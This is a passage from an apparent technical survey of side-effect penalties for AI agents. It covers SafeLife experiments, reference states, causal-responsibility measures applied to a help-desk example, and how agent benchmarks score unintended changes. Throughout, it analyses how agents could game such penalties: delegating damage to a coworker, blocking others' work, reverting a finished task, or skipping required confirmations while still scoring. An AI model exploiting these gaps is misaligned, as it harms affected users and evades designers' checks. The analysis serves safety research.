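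Wainwright and Eckersley scored side effects against a run without the agent, but they did not match the random numbers in the two runs. They let the simulation continue for 1,000 steps after the agent finished and calculated how often each square held each type of cell, then did the same for the same 1,000 steps of the run without the agent. If a square is yellow for 30% of those steps in both runs, it adds nothing to the score.

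The score is the earth-mover distance, the least total movement needed to turn one pattern of averages into the other. Moving a cell by one square adds about 0.2, while moving it a long way adds nearly 1, about as much as creating or destroying a cell.

This method compares two averages, whereas the failed comparison in the vase example set a single outcome against an average. If the designer compared the share of broken vases over many visits, the agent would get a penalty of 0 for leaving visitors alone and 0.10 for stopping them, so the comparison would be fair without matching seeds. One weakness is that an agent that stopped every visitor and then broke the vase itself in a random 10% of cases would also get a penalty of 0, while the seed-matched penalty would be 0.18.

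The method's other weakness is that it takes all 1,000 states from one continuing run. That works for yellow cells, which die out and grow back many times. But a broken vase stays broken in all 1,000 states, so for lasting events the method amounts to comparing two independent runs.

SafeLife's method also has a noise floor. Where cells appear at random, two samples taken with the agent doing nothing differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells. This difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of sampled states, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 states.

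Wainwright and Eckersley used this score only for evaluation. During training, they penalized the agent for each cell that differed from the starting state. On boards with spawners where the agent had to remove red cells, the results were:

| Penalty per changed cell | Share of the task completed | Damage to green patterns | Change in random yellow patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
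| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The figures are shares of the largest possible value, and the 0.09 in the first row is about what the noise floor alone would give. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent changed almost all the yellow patterns, because removing new cells brought the board closer to its starting state. This is the same interference as in the sushi restaurant, but on boards far too large for tabular methods. When Wainwright and Eckersley raised the penalty to 1.5, the agent did almost nothing.

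A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested the attainable-utility penalty on SafeLife. The penalty compares the Q-value of an action with that of a no-op. Q-values are expected rewards, so the comparison already averages over random events and doesn't need matched seeds. For a goal that needs the vase intact, a no-op has a Q-value of 0.9 and stopping the visitor has a Q-value of 1, so the penalty is 0.1 for interfering and zero for leaving the visitor alone.

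The earlier gridworld experiments had used several other goals, and computing Q-values for goals over every possible SafeLife board would have been infeasible. The researchers therefore used a single goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to summarize what it saw as one number, which became the reward for the other goal. A second network spent a million steps learning the Q-values, and only then did the agent train with the penalty. The comparison was with an agent trained without one:

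| Task | Random spawners? | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns, easy boards | no | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns, easy boards | no | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | no | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns | yes | 39% | 111% |

The attainable utility penalty worked well on the boards with random events, where the simple penalty measured from the starting state usually left the agent with no reward. On two of the three kinds of static board, the simple penalty prevented more side effects than the attainable utility penalty, but the agent earned less reward under the simple penalty.

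These results provide little evidence about interference, because the score counted only damage to the green patterns. An agent could have walled in or destroyed the spawners without worsening its score. The researchers also tested the agents on the boards they had trained on. There too, the agent's behavior depended on the scale of the penalty. At a final value of 0.5, five times the standard setting, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

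Reachability measures are harder to use in random environments. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that nearly every state the agent visits there is unique, so it can almost never return to exactly the same state.

### What the comparison costs

A 40-step episode needs one do-nothing run of 40 steps. If the agent is a language model, this run takes little compute because the idle agent makes no model calls. The designer can also save the run and reuse it for every training episode that starts from the same state with the same seed.

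The stepwise reference with rollouts needs far more, because it compares two rollouts at each of the 40 steps, or 80 in total. An idle rollout from the state after step 9 begins with the agent doing nothing at step 10, so it passes through the state needed for the comparison at step 10. If chance events are matched, the simulator can store that rollout and use it for both steps. It then needs one rollout from the starting state and one after each of the 40 actions, or 41 in total.

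| Reference | Extra runs | Extra simulated steps, if all runs end at step 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do-nothing run | 1 | 40 |
| Stepwise with rollouts | 80 | 1,600 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, reused | 41 | 820 |

This count treats the last rollout from the agent's own state as empty, because the episode ends there. If a simulated customer makes one language model call per step, the reused rollouts take 820 calls per episode, and the designer can carry them over to the next episode only if the agent takes the same actions again. If any noise remains, the designer has to repeat runs to average it out, which adds more calls. The learned Q-values of attainable utility avoid the extra runs but take longer to train. In SafeLife, training with them took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 without a penalty.

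A do-nothing run requires only a simulator that can restart from a saved state with a given seed, but rollouts require forking, which means copying the environment in the middle of an episode and letting the copies continue separately. Khurdi's database took 0.304 seconds to copy, so 41 copies would take about 12 seconds per episode.

A usable snapshot has to include the database, files, the simulated clock, the queue of scheduled jobs, any open sessions and what each simulated customer remembers of its conversations. If it leaves out the queue, the nightly job may never run in the copy, and the comparison will wrongly count 40 unarchived tickets as a side effect of the agent. With ordinary random streams, the snapshot must also record how far each stream has advanced. Generators that compute numbers from event names have no position to record, so the copy needs only the seed. Designers cannot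 copy an outside service such as a live payment system, so they have to replace it with a simulated one first.

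## Who is charged when other actors respond to the agent?

In nearly all the help-desk examples so far, the coworker and the customers did the same thing whatever the agent did. In a real office, the agent's actions can change what happens elsewhere. People read messages and act on them, and a scheduled job sometimes has nothing left to do because its work is already done. As a result, some rows that differ from the reference state may be ones the agent never touched, and a row it did touch may not differ at all.

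*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) observed that existing work had looked at the side effects of a single agent, and listed settings with several agents as an open question. Most of the methods for dividing responsibility come from philosophy, causal modeling and game theory, and their authors had other uses in mind. Two new cases at the help desk show what each method would do as a side-effect penalty:

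- **The tidying request.** The agent asks a coworker to tidy up duplicate customer records, and the message adds one row to the database. A few steps later the coworker deletes 12 records. Without the message, the coworker would have deleted none.
- **The early deletion.** The agent deletes a row from the activity log. A cleanup job would have deleted that row an hour later, but it finds the row gone and does nothing.

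In both cases the agent also corrects the address on order 17, which adds one row to the count under every reference. The table leaves out that row. It also leaves out the 44 rows that others change every night, which are counted only when the reference is the starting state.

| Reference state | Rows counted for the tidying request | Rows counted for the early deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | 13 | 1 |
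| Do-nothing run, compared in the morning | 13 | 0 |
| Stepwise, without rollouts | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts, compared in the morning | 13 | 0 |

Suppose an agent sends a coworker a message asking them to tidy a database, and the coworker deletes 12 records. The records still exist in the run where the agent does nothing, so the deletion counts against the agent. Rollouts give the same result if the simulator plays the coworker in both copies. Without rollouts, the comparison takes place one step after the agent sends the message, before the coworker has read it. By the time the coworker deletes the records, both versions of the database contain the message, so only the message counts against the agent.

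The log row is gone by morning whether or not the agent acts, so the do-nothing run and the rollouts show no difference. The stepwise reference without rollouts shows a difference because it compares the two versions while the row still exists in one of them. Measuring against the starting state gives a difference of 1, but an idle agent would get the same result.

### Whether the coworker's deletions should count

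Suppose the 12 records actually belonged to different customers who shared names. The agent's request was reasonable and the coworker made the mistake. Three of the four comparisons still count the 12 rows against the agent, which is harsh as a judgment of its conduct.

Counting the coworker's mistakes against the agent is easier to defend as a training signal, because the agent chose the wording of the request. Suppose the coworker misreads a vague request in 10% of runs and deletes 12 real customers, and deletes nothing in the other runs. The vague request then counts for 2.2 rows on average, 1 for the request itself and 1.2 for the deleted customers, which gives a penalty of 0.022. A request that lists the record numbers, which the coworker never misreads, has a penalty of 0.01. Counting the coworker's mistakes therefore gives the agent a small reason to write clearly.

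If the penalty counts only the message, the agent can also reduce its penalty by getting someone else to do the damage. Deleting 200 open tickets itself would add a penalty of 2, while asking the coworker to delete them would add 0.01. An agent rewarded for keeping the queue short would learn to ask, and comparing against the stepwise reference without rollouts would show only one new message each time.

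If the penalty instead counts everything that follows from a message, it discourages useful warnings. Suppose the agent notices that 30 orders have the wrong postcode and tells the coworker, who corrects them. The message and the corrections come to 31 rows, a penalty of 0.31, while an agent that says nothing has no penalty. The penalty grows with the number of errors the coworker fixes, so the agent learns to keep quiet unless the designer rewards such warnings separately.

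The row count makes this worse, since it gives the same penalty for removing 12 true duplicates as for deleting 12 customers. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty in such cases as a sign that the designer should give feedback. At the help desk, a person could read the agent's message, look at the 12 records and decide who made the mistake. That is practical for evaluating an agent on a few hundred runs, but not for training it on many thousands.

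### Pre-empted causes

The early deletion is a case of pre-emption, in which one event causes an outcome and so prevents another event from causing it. Comparing the agent's run with the do-nothing run applies what lawyers and philosophers call the but-for test, by which the agent caused a change if the change would not have happened without the agent. This test fails in cases of pre-emption. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so the but-for test does not count the heart attack as a cause of his death, although it plainly killed him. The philosopher David Lewis used such examples to argue that an event can cause an outcome that would have happened without it, and Beckers and colleagues report that this conclusion is now universally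 accepted.

One argument for counting nothing at the help desk is that by morning the office is just as it would have been, but the row was still missing for an hour. If a coworker needed it in that hour to approve a refund and turned the customer down, a comparison with the do-nothing run in the morning would still reveal the missing refund. If the row recorded one of the agent's own mistakes, and a supervisor would have read it in that hour and only made a mental note, the two databases would match even though the supervisor missed the record.

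The designer can catch the missing hour by comparing more often. With one step per minute and a penalty at every step, 60 minutes add up to 0.60, which is 60 times the penalty for permanently deleting a note when the designer compares only once, in the morning. The weighted average that Krakovna and colleagues take over a rollout is more moderate. If the cleanup job is due n steps after the agent deletes the row, the two copies differ by one row until then and by none afterwards, so the formula gives

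charge = 1 − γⁿ

This is about 0.45 of a row when γ is 0.99 and n is 60. It shrinks towards 0 as γ approaches 1, because the average then gives more weight to the time after the job has run.

A charge of 0 also affects what the agent learns. If the cleanup job runs in every training episode, the agent is never penalized for deleting log rows that the job would delete anyway, and it may keep deleting such rows in an office where the job is broken. A designer can vary the episodes so that the job fails to run in, say, one in ten. Deleting a row early then counts as 0.1 of a row on average.

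### Holding the other actors fixed

Philosophers and computer scientists have repaired the but-for test with causal models. A causal model lists the relevant facts and gives an equation for each. The log row needs three:

- the agent deletes the row: A = 1
- the job deletes the row: J = 1 if A = 0, otherwise J = 0
- the row is missing in the morning: M = 1 if A = 1 or J = 1, otherwise M = 0

The but-for test sets A to 0 and recomputes the rest. J becomes 1 and M is still 1, so the agent's deletion does not count as a cause. Beckers and colleagues use a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that also allows some of the other facts to be held at their actual values. The job deleted nothing in the actual run, so J may stay at 0. With A and J both at 0, the row survives, so the agent's deletion is an actual cause of the row's absence.

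In the tidying request, the coworker would delete nothing without the message, so the message is a cause of all 12 deletions. Showing this doesn't require holding anything fixed. The coworker's decision to delete also passes the but-for test and is equally a cause. An agent penalized for every row it caused to change would be charged for 13 rows for the request and 1 for the log row.

Beckers and colleagues count a cause as harmful only if it leaves someone worse off than a default, which the modeler has to justify. They point out that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in European countries where tips aren't expected. If everyone in the office expects the log row to be gone by morning, deleting it early harms nobody under this definition, so the 1 changes back to a 0.

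Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a default action instead, such as doing nothing:

harm = average of max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action))

U is the value of the outcome to the person affected. The average covers only the chance events consistent with what actually happened. The measure is close to a comparison with a do-nothing run that has a matched random seed, except that it measures value and ignores gains.

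Their medical example shows why the matching matters. A disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover. But 10% of all patients would have recovered untreated and are killed by the second treatment, so its harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's harm is 0.

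If we replace U with the row count, so that each changed row lowers the value by one, the total harm is 13 rows for the tidying request and 0 for the early deletion, the same as with the do-nothing run. For cases of pre-emption, Richens and colleagues also define a direct harm that leaves out effects running through other actors. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. If we remove Alice's theft but keep the fact that Eve stole nothing, Bob still has his clubs, so Alice harmed him. By the same reasoning, the direct harm of deleting the log row is 1.

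Direct harm gives the wrong result for the tidying request. Because it holds the coworker's behavior fixed, the coworker also deletes the 12 records in the baseline, even though no message arrived there. The deletions cancel, leaving only the message. Direct harm therefore gives 1 row in each case, the same as the stepwise reference without rollouts, and leaves the agent just as free to delegate damage.

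A designer could count the effects that run through coworkers and leave out those that run through scheduled jobs, which gives 13 and 1. But this would also leave out most of the damage from an agent that switches off the nightly job, because that damage runs through a job too. If the job is held fixed as not running, the 40 tickets are unarchived on both sides of the comparison, and only the settings row counts.

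Richens and colleagues accept that no single choice of which effects to count suits every case. They compare a thief who takes one dollar, and so prevents a worse thief from taking two, with someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Both cases have the same causal model, but they use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because preventing the torture was the reason for the shot. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeler who can choose which effects count can tailor the result.

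They also object to using the default action as the baseline. A doctor who prescribes what the guidelines recommend may set off a rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is 0 by definition, even though the doctor clearly harmed the patient. The help desk has the same problem if office procedure tells the agent to report duplicates to a coworker and the designer makes that procedure the default. Reporting a duplicate would then add no penalty, whatever the coworker deletes.

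The difference reward, used in multi-agent learning, is a simpler relative of direct harm. Each team member receives the team's result minus the result the team would have had if that member had taken a default action and everyone else had done what they did. Used as a penalty, it gives 1 in both examples because, like direct harm, it holds the coworker's deletions and the job's inactivity fixed. It is meant to show each learner its own contribution, excluding its influence on teammates.

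### Splitting the charge

Each method so far puts the whole of a change on the agent or none of it. Other methods give each actor a share. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility, which Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, adapt to several agents that act over time:

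degree of responsibility = m / k

Here k is the number of actions in the cause plus the number of actions that must be held fixed, and m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause. If there are several causes, the highest value counts.

The agent's message causes the coworker's deletions without anything held fixed, so the agent's degree is 1 and all 13 rows count against it. The coworker's degree for the 12 deletions is also 1, which is possible because degrees need not add up to one. For the log row, the agent's deletion is a cause only if the job's inactivity is held fixed. With one action as the cause and one held fixed, the agent's degree is ½, so half a row counts against it. This result requires the designer to treat the job as an actor, because only actions can be held fixed in Triantafyllou and colleagues' version. If the job were part of the environment, the agent's deletion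 would not be a cause.

The formula can also reward bad intentions. In another of their examples, an assassin poisons a victim's water. If the assassin would have poisoned it later if the first attempt had not taken place, the degree falls from 1 to ½, because the formula has to hold the second attempt fixed. A help-desk agent could halve its charge in the same way by being ready to repeat the damage. The researchers fix this by not counting actions the agent itself would have taken, so only someone else's backup plan lowers its share.

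Triantafyllou and colleagues found a further problem with actors who respond to what they see. Suppose a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin who is watching poisons the other drink. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because the victim survives if we change that choice and hold the assassin's fixed. But the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome. Similarly, a help desk agent might file a record in one of two folders while a coworker who wants it gone deletes it from whichever folder it is in. Triantafyllou and colleagues changed the definition so that the agent would not be a cause of the deletion. When they corrected for this fault and a related one in simulated rounds of the card game Goofspiel, the total change in the players' degrees of responsibility reached 50% to 112%, depending on the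 method.

The Shapley value, from game theory, gives shares that do add up. It looks at every order in which the actors could join in and averages how much each one adds on joining. With two actors, the designer needs four results, counted as rows changed by morning:

| Who is active | Tidying request | Early deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Agent only | 1 | 1 |
| Coworker or job only | 0 | 1 |
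| Both | 13 | 1 |

In the tidying request, the agent adds 1 row if it joins first and 13 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 7 rows, and the coworker's is 6. In the early deletion, the agent adds either 1 row or none, so its share is ½ a row. The cleanup job is charged the other half, even though it never carried out the deletion.

Sharing the charge weakens the incentive to delegate but doesn't remove it. The agent would be charged 12 rows for deleting the records itself and 7 for asking a coworker to delete them. Longer chains reduce the charge further. If the request passes through three coworkers, each of whom has to act before the records are deleted, the agent's share of the 12 deletions falls from 6 rows to 3, not counting its share of the extra messages.

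A designer may want to see how an effect reached the database before deciding how to divide it. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, measure the part that passes through other actors. Their example is an AI that recommends sepsis treatments to a clinician, who can override it. A different recommendation might lead to a better outcome only because the clinician responds differently, not because the treatment is better.

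Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split an action's total effect into a part that runs through the actors' later responses and a part that runs through the change in the environment. They use the Shapley value to divide the first part among the actors. For one simulated patient whose treatment failed, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. They attribute 45.6% of that effect to how the AI and the clinician would have responded afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. They also tested the method in a gridworld where a language model instructs two trained agents.

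Applied to the number of rows changed since the start, this split separates the two help-desk cases:

| Action | Directly | Through others | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tidying request | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Early deletion | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Switching off the nightly job | 1 | −40 | −39 |

The early deletion comes to 0 because the agent deleted one row and left the cleanup job one fewer to delete. The last row shows why a designer can't just ignore the negative numbers. Ignoring them would correctly count the early deletion as 1 row, but it would also count switching off the nightly job as 1 row. In both cases a job does less than it would have done, and the split does not show whether its work got done anyway.

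These methods all require knowing what would have happened in one particular run if one action had been different. Data alone cannot determine this, because models that fit the same data can predict different outcomes. Triantafyllou and colleagues add an assumption about how chance enters the equations. A designer who has written the simulator and matched its chance events across runs has already specified this, except for actors played by a language model.

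The number of runs is also a problem. Deciding whether one event caused another in Halpern and Pearl's sense is intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect the models that matter in practice to be small, but a model of an office would not be. If ten other actions could be held fixed, there are 1,024 combinations to try for each of the agent's actions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the more promising combinations first, to find causes with less computation.

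### Counting what other actors lose

Another approach is to ask what the agent's behavior leaves other people able to do, whoever made the change. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to the agent's reward at the end of its run. Leaving out the discount for later rewards, it is

bonus = α · Σᵥ P(V) · min(V(s_end), V(s₀))

V(s) is the total reward that another actor can expect from state s onwards. P(V) is the probability that V correctly describes this actor's prospects, and α is how much the agent should care about them. Because of the minimum, the agent loses reward when others end up worse off than at the start, but gains none by making them better off.

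If the 12 records the coworker deleted were true duplicates, nobody can do less than before, so the tidying request adds no penalty, even for the message. If they were real customers, the penalty depends on how much those customers and the staff who serve them have lost. This is the only method here whose result depends on whether the coworker made a mistake, although it still penalizes the agent for the loss. For the log row, the comparison at the end gives 0.

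The same paper has a version for actors who work at the same time as the agent. It gives the agent a share of the others' rewards as they receive them. The early deletion would then lower the agent's reward only if somebody needed the row during the missing hour, and in proportion to how much the loss mattered to them.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this version in a gridworld where two agents have to share one key to make a box. When the first agent gave the other's reward a weight below about 0.011, it left with the key and scored −24, while the other agent scored −123. Above that weight, it returned the key, which lowered its own score by 1 and raised the other's by 90. When the weight was above 1, it let the other agent use the key first.

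A larger weight can also lead to interference. In a second gridworld, one actor has a garden on the shortest path to the exit. With a small weight on that actor, the agent walked around the garden. With a weight ten times as large, it built a fence, which reduced its own reward by 50 and forced a third actor to take the longer route. A help-desk agent that gave customers a very high weight might lock the coworker out of the customer records.

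Because the comparison is with the starting state, the agent also gains by stopping a coworker who has a good reason to close an account. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues chose the starting state as one of the simplest references, and a designer could instead use the state reached when the agent does nothing.

The harder requirement is knowing everyone's goals. The researchers say they have not addressed how to obtain a realistic set of goals, and that rewards for different actors may be on very different scales. Knowing the goals is somewhat easier in a simulated office, because the designer writes each simulated customer's instructions and knows what the customer wants. The designer still has to decide how many points a lost refund is worth compared with a coworker's wasted hour.

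| Method | Tidying request | Early deletion | What the designer has to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual causation | 13 | 1 | how every actor would respond, with any set of the others held fixed |
| Degree of responsibility | 13 | ½ | the same, and which processes count as actors |
| Total harm | 13 | 0 | a default action, the value of each outcome, matched chance events |
| Direct harm | 1 | 1 | the same, and which effects to leave out |
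| Difference reward | 1 | 1 | a default action, and what the others did |
| Shapley value | 7 | ½ | the result for every combination of active and idle actors |
| What others can still achieve | 0 if the records were duplicates, otherwise the loss to those affected | the loss to anyone who needed the row | every actor's goals, on a common scale |

### A cheaper way to count both cases

A designer who wants to count 13 rows for the request and 1 for the log row can count each row that the agent wrote itself or that differs from the do-nothing run in the morning, counting it once if both are true. The request then adds the message and the 12 deletions, and the early deletion adds the log row. The address adds one more row each time, as before. The meddling agent still has 42 rows, the careless one 2 and the careful one 1. The designer needs only the do-nothing run and a log of the agent's own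 writes, not a full theory of causation.

Under this count, the agent gains nothing by changing the address back after it has collected its reward, because the row still counts. An agent that has to pause the nightly job still gains by resuming it, because that cuts the count from 42 rows to 2. But the careless agent no longer gains by restoring the note it deleted, because it has already written to that row. The designer would have to accept this small drawback or reward the repair.

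The combined count does not distinguish helpful messages from harmful ones. It still counts 31 rows against an agent that reports 30 wrong postcodes, and the same number against an agent whose careless message leads the coworker to spoil 30 correct ones. Only the task reward, or a deviation measure that can tell a corrected postcode from a spoiled one, can distinguish these two agents.

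## What do current agent benchmarks compare against?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each run. If the agent works with office software, the rule should test whether the agent did its task and whether it changed anything else. To check for other changes, most benchmarks in this section compare the final data with a copy saved at the start or with the result of a recorded correct solution, or they keep a log of who made each change. None of them compares the final data with the result of a run in which the agent does nothing.

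### Copies taken before and after the run

Agent-Diff, the benchmark by Pysklo and colleagues, has 224 tasks: 60 on Google Calendar, 59 on the messaging service Slack, 57 on the issue tracker Linear and 48 on the file store Box. The agent works on replicas that respond as the real services would but keep their data in a database the researchers control. They copy every table just before and just after the run and sort the differences into three sets:

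added = rows whose identifier appears only in the second copy

deleted = rows whose identifier appears only in the first copy

modified = rows whose identifier appears in both copies, with different contents

Each task comes with assertions about these sets. In one Box task, the agent has to find two copies of a text file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled one and tag the other. One assertion requires the misfiled copy to be in the deleted set, and the other requires the tag to appear in the modified set. An agent earns a point for each assertion it satisfies, but the whole task scores zero if the sets include a change that no assertion covers. An agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions and also deletes an unrelated file therefore scores zero.

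This is the starting-state reference with a list of expected changes. Pysklo and colleagues write that the differences "reflect only the actions of the evaluated agent". That is true only if the sandbox contains no coworkers or scheduled jobs, which could make changes even in an isolated run. The replicas also leave out background work that the real services do, such as sending notifications. The researchers consider this work irrelevant because the agent never sees it.

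Suppose we scored the help desk this way, with a single assertion that order 17 has its new address. If nobody else is active, the careful agent passes and the careless and meddling agents fail, as they should. Once the nightly job, the coworker and the customer are active too, the careful agent's run contains 44 changed rows that the assertion doesn't cover, the careless agent's 45 and the meddling agent's 5, so all three score zero. A penalty proportional to these counts would reward interference, as any penalty measured from the starting state does. The all-or-nothing rule gives no credit for blocking only some of the other changes, but it does reward removing all of them. Only the agent that puts back all 44 rows before morning passes, because the new address is then the only change left.

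The task's author could add assertions for what the others will do, but would have to predict the night's events by hand, as with a list of exempt changes. The careful agent would fail again if the customer happened to send two replies.

AppWorld, a set of simulated apps from 2024, appears to rest on the same assumption. *Learning What to Change* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes its tests as programs that check how the data changed and whether any app had unintended side effects. Froger and colleagues list AppWorld among the benchmarks whose environments change only when the agent acts. If someone added a scheduled job to the simulation, the same tests could attribute the job's changes to the agent.

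### The result of a recorded solution

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, simulate the customer service desks of an online shop, with 115 tasks, and an airline, with 50. A language model plays the customer, who can talk to the agent but cannot change the database. For each task, the researchers recorded the database writes that a correct agent would make. The score is

reward = r_action × r_output

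where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the recorded writes produce, and r_output is 1 if the agent told the customer everything she needed to know. Each is otherwise 0.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange, and under her instructions, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The recorded solution is a single write that returns the bottle. The agent's replies must also include two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, because she wants to know how much each option would save her.

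The state after the recorded solution is a fourth kind of reference state here. Unlike the starting state or a do-nothing run, it already includes the finished task, so completing the task doesn't count as a deviation but undoing it does. An agent that corrects the address on order 17, collects its reward and then changes the address back would gain 0.01 when measured against the do-nothing run, but lose 0.01 when measured against the state after the recorded solution.

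When nobody else acts, τ-bench's comparison is the same as Agent-Diff's, because the reference is the starting state plus the expected changes. Pysklo and colleagues still criticize τ-bench for checking only the target state and overlooking accidental changes to unrelated data. That criticism doesn't fit Yao and colleagues' description, in which the final database has to be identical to the reference, so an agent that deletes an unrelated order also fails.

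The comparison can go wrong once other actors change the database. The result depends on whether those actors are also active when the designer replays the recorded solution. At the help desk, the number of rows that differ from the reference would be:

| Agent | Replay with nobody else acting | Replay with the others acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 44 | 0 |
| Careless | 45 | 1 |
| Meddling | 5 | 41 |
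| Undoes the night's work | 0 | 44 |

At the original β of 0.01, the careful agent scores 0.56 and the meddling agent 0.95 if the designer replays the address correction on a quiet copy of the database. If the others act during the replay, the careful agent scores 1.00 and the meddling agent 0.59. τ-bench can use the quiet copy because, as *ARE* (2025) points out, its simulated shop changes only through the agent's calls.

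The second kind of replay also works when the agent has to pause the nightly job to correct the address. The recorded solution would pause the job, correct the address and resume the job, so an agent that left the job paused would differ from the reference in 41 rows, and one that resumed it would differ in none. This replay penalizes neglect as well, because the reference for the unstaffed desk contains the 60 answers that an idle agent never writes. As with the do-nothing run, the designer has to match chance events between the two runs.

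The main drawback is that somebody has to produce a correct solution for every task, and the task must have only one correct result. To meet these requirements, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, let a GPT-4 agent try the task, removed any ambiguity they found and tried again. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates. If the instruction didn't specify a payment method, for example, the customer might choose a different one in each run, and an agent that served her correctly would fail.

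Many office tasks don't have a single correct result. The 60 replies at the unstaffed desk, for example, would differ from the recorded wording even if all were good. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains agents partly by comparing final databases, notes that neither a reference sequence of actions nor the final database is always enough to tell whether a run was valid. Two correct agents may look things up in a different order or ask for a different number of results.

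A matching end state can also hide faults along the way. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adopts the τ-bench rule but acknowledges that the rule reduces a run to one yes-or-no check and does not measure efficiency or the quality of the conversation. In a more serious example from Yao and colleagues, the shop's rules require the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that issues the correct return without asking still gets the full reward. An agent that deletes a note and restores it exactly before the end would also pass.

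### When the customer changes things too

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer its own tools. Its new set of tasks covers support for a phone company. The agent has six tools that change the company's records, and the customer has 15 that change the state of a simulated phone. If the phone has no signal because it is in airplane mode, the agent has to work out the cause and ask the customer to turn the setting off, because it cannot do so itself. Some of the agent's actions also affect the phone. For example, the phone can roam abroad only if the agent has enabled roaming on the company's side.

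Each task is built from small problems with three parts. The first sets up the fault (airplane mode on), the second records the calls that solve it (airplane mode off), and the third tests the result (the phone has service). The recorded calls may be the agent's or the customer's. Each task is checked before use to confirm that it remains unsolved until all the recorded calls have run.

For its phone tasks, τ²-bench tests only the result and doesn't compare the final state with any reference state. It could have compared the final data with the result of a reference solution's tool calls, as τ-bench does, and it lists that comparison among five possible tests. A likely advantage of testing only the result is that the agent doesn't fail because the customer flipped an extra switch while getting the phone to work.

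The disadvantage is that the test misses any change its assertions don't cover. At the help desk, the careful, careless and meddling agents would all pass an assertion that order 17 has the right address. The designer could add an assertion that the nightly job is switched on, which would catch the meddling agent but not one that deletes notes.

An agent can also fail this kind of test because of the customer's mistakes. Two people reviewed each of 50 phone-support conversations and found errors by the simulated customer in eight of them. In three of those, the error made the task impossible to complete. Errors were more frequent in the older tasks, where the customer could only talk, and appeared in 40% of the shop conversations and 47% of the airline ones. Barres and colleagues attribute the improvement to the phone's tools, which limit what the customer can do. The customer is also supposed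 to act only when the agent asks.

They also tested the agent without a customer, giving it a written description of the problem and control over the phone. Adding the customer back lowered the success rate by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini, both models from early 2025. Some of that drop comes from agents explaining things badly and some may come from customers misunderstanding good explanations, but the overall score counts both against the agent. Ordinary benchmark scores therefore also depend on who is held responsible for delegated work, as in the earlier example of the coworker who deleted 12 records.

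### A log that names the author of each change

The third design logs events instead of comparing two states. *ARE*, from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes a platform of the same name that records everything that happens as an event with a time and a source. Each tool belongs to the agent, the user or the environment, so the log shows which of them made each call. An email the agent sends is an agent event, a user's answer is a user event, and a scheduled message from a friend is an environment event.

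Gaia2, the benchmark built on this platform, has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone. People wrote 800 of them, and the other 320 are variations on these. For each scenario, annotators recorded the smallest set of write actions that solves it, along with which actions have to come before which. A program called the verifier then checks the agent's write actions against this record:

1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool. If any count differs from the recorded one, the run fails.
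2. It looks for a matching agent action for each recorded one. Identifiers, such as which email the agent replied to, have to be the same. A language model judges whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent.
3. It checks that the agent had already done everything that had to come first.
4. Where the scenario sets a delay, it checks that the agent acted within a tolerance window around the right moment.

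The agent can read without limit, because reading doesn't change the data. Froger and colleagues found that the verifier agreed with human judgments in 98% of 450 runs, whereas a language model that read the agent's actions and the criteria agreed in 72%.

This design works well in the help desk example. The recorded solution is one write, the new address. The careful agent passes no matter what the nightly job, the coworker and the customer do, because their 44 changes appear under other names. The careless and meddling agents each make one extra write and fail, and the agent that undoes the night's work makes 44 extra writes. The designer doesn't need a second run or matched random events. Gaia2 relies on this design in its "noise" scenarios, where by default ten irrelevant events a minute, such as incoming emails, change the phone's data while the agent works.

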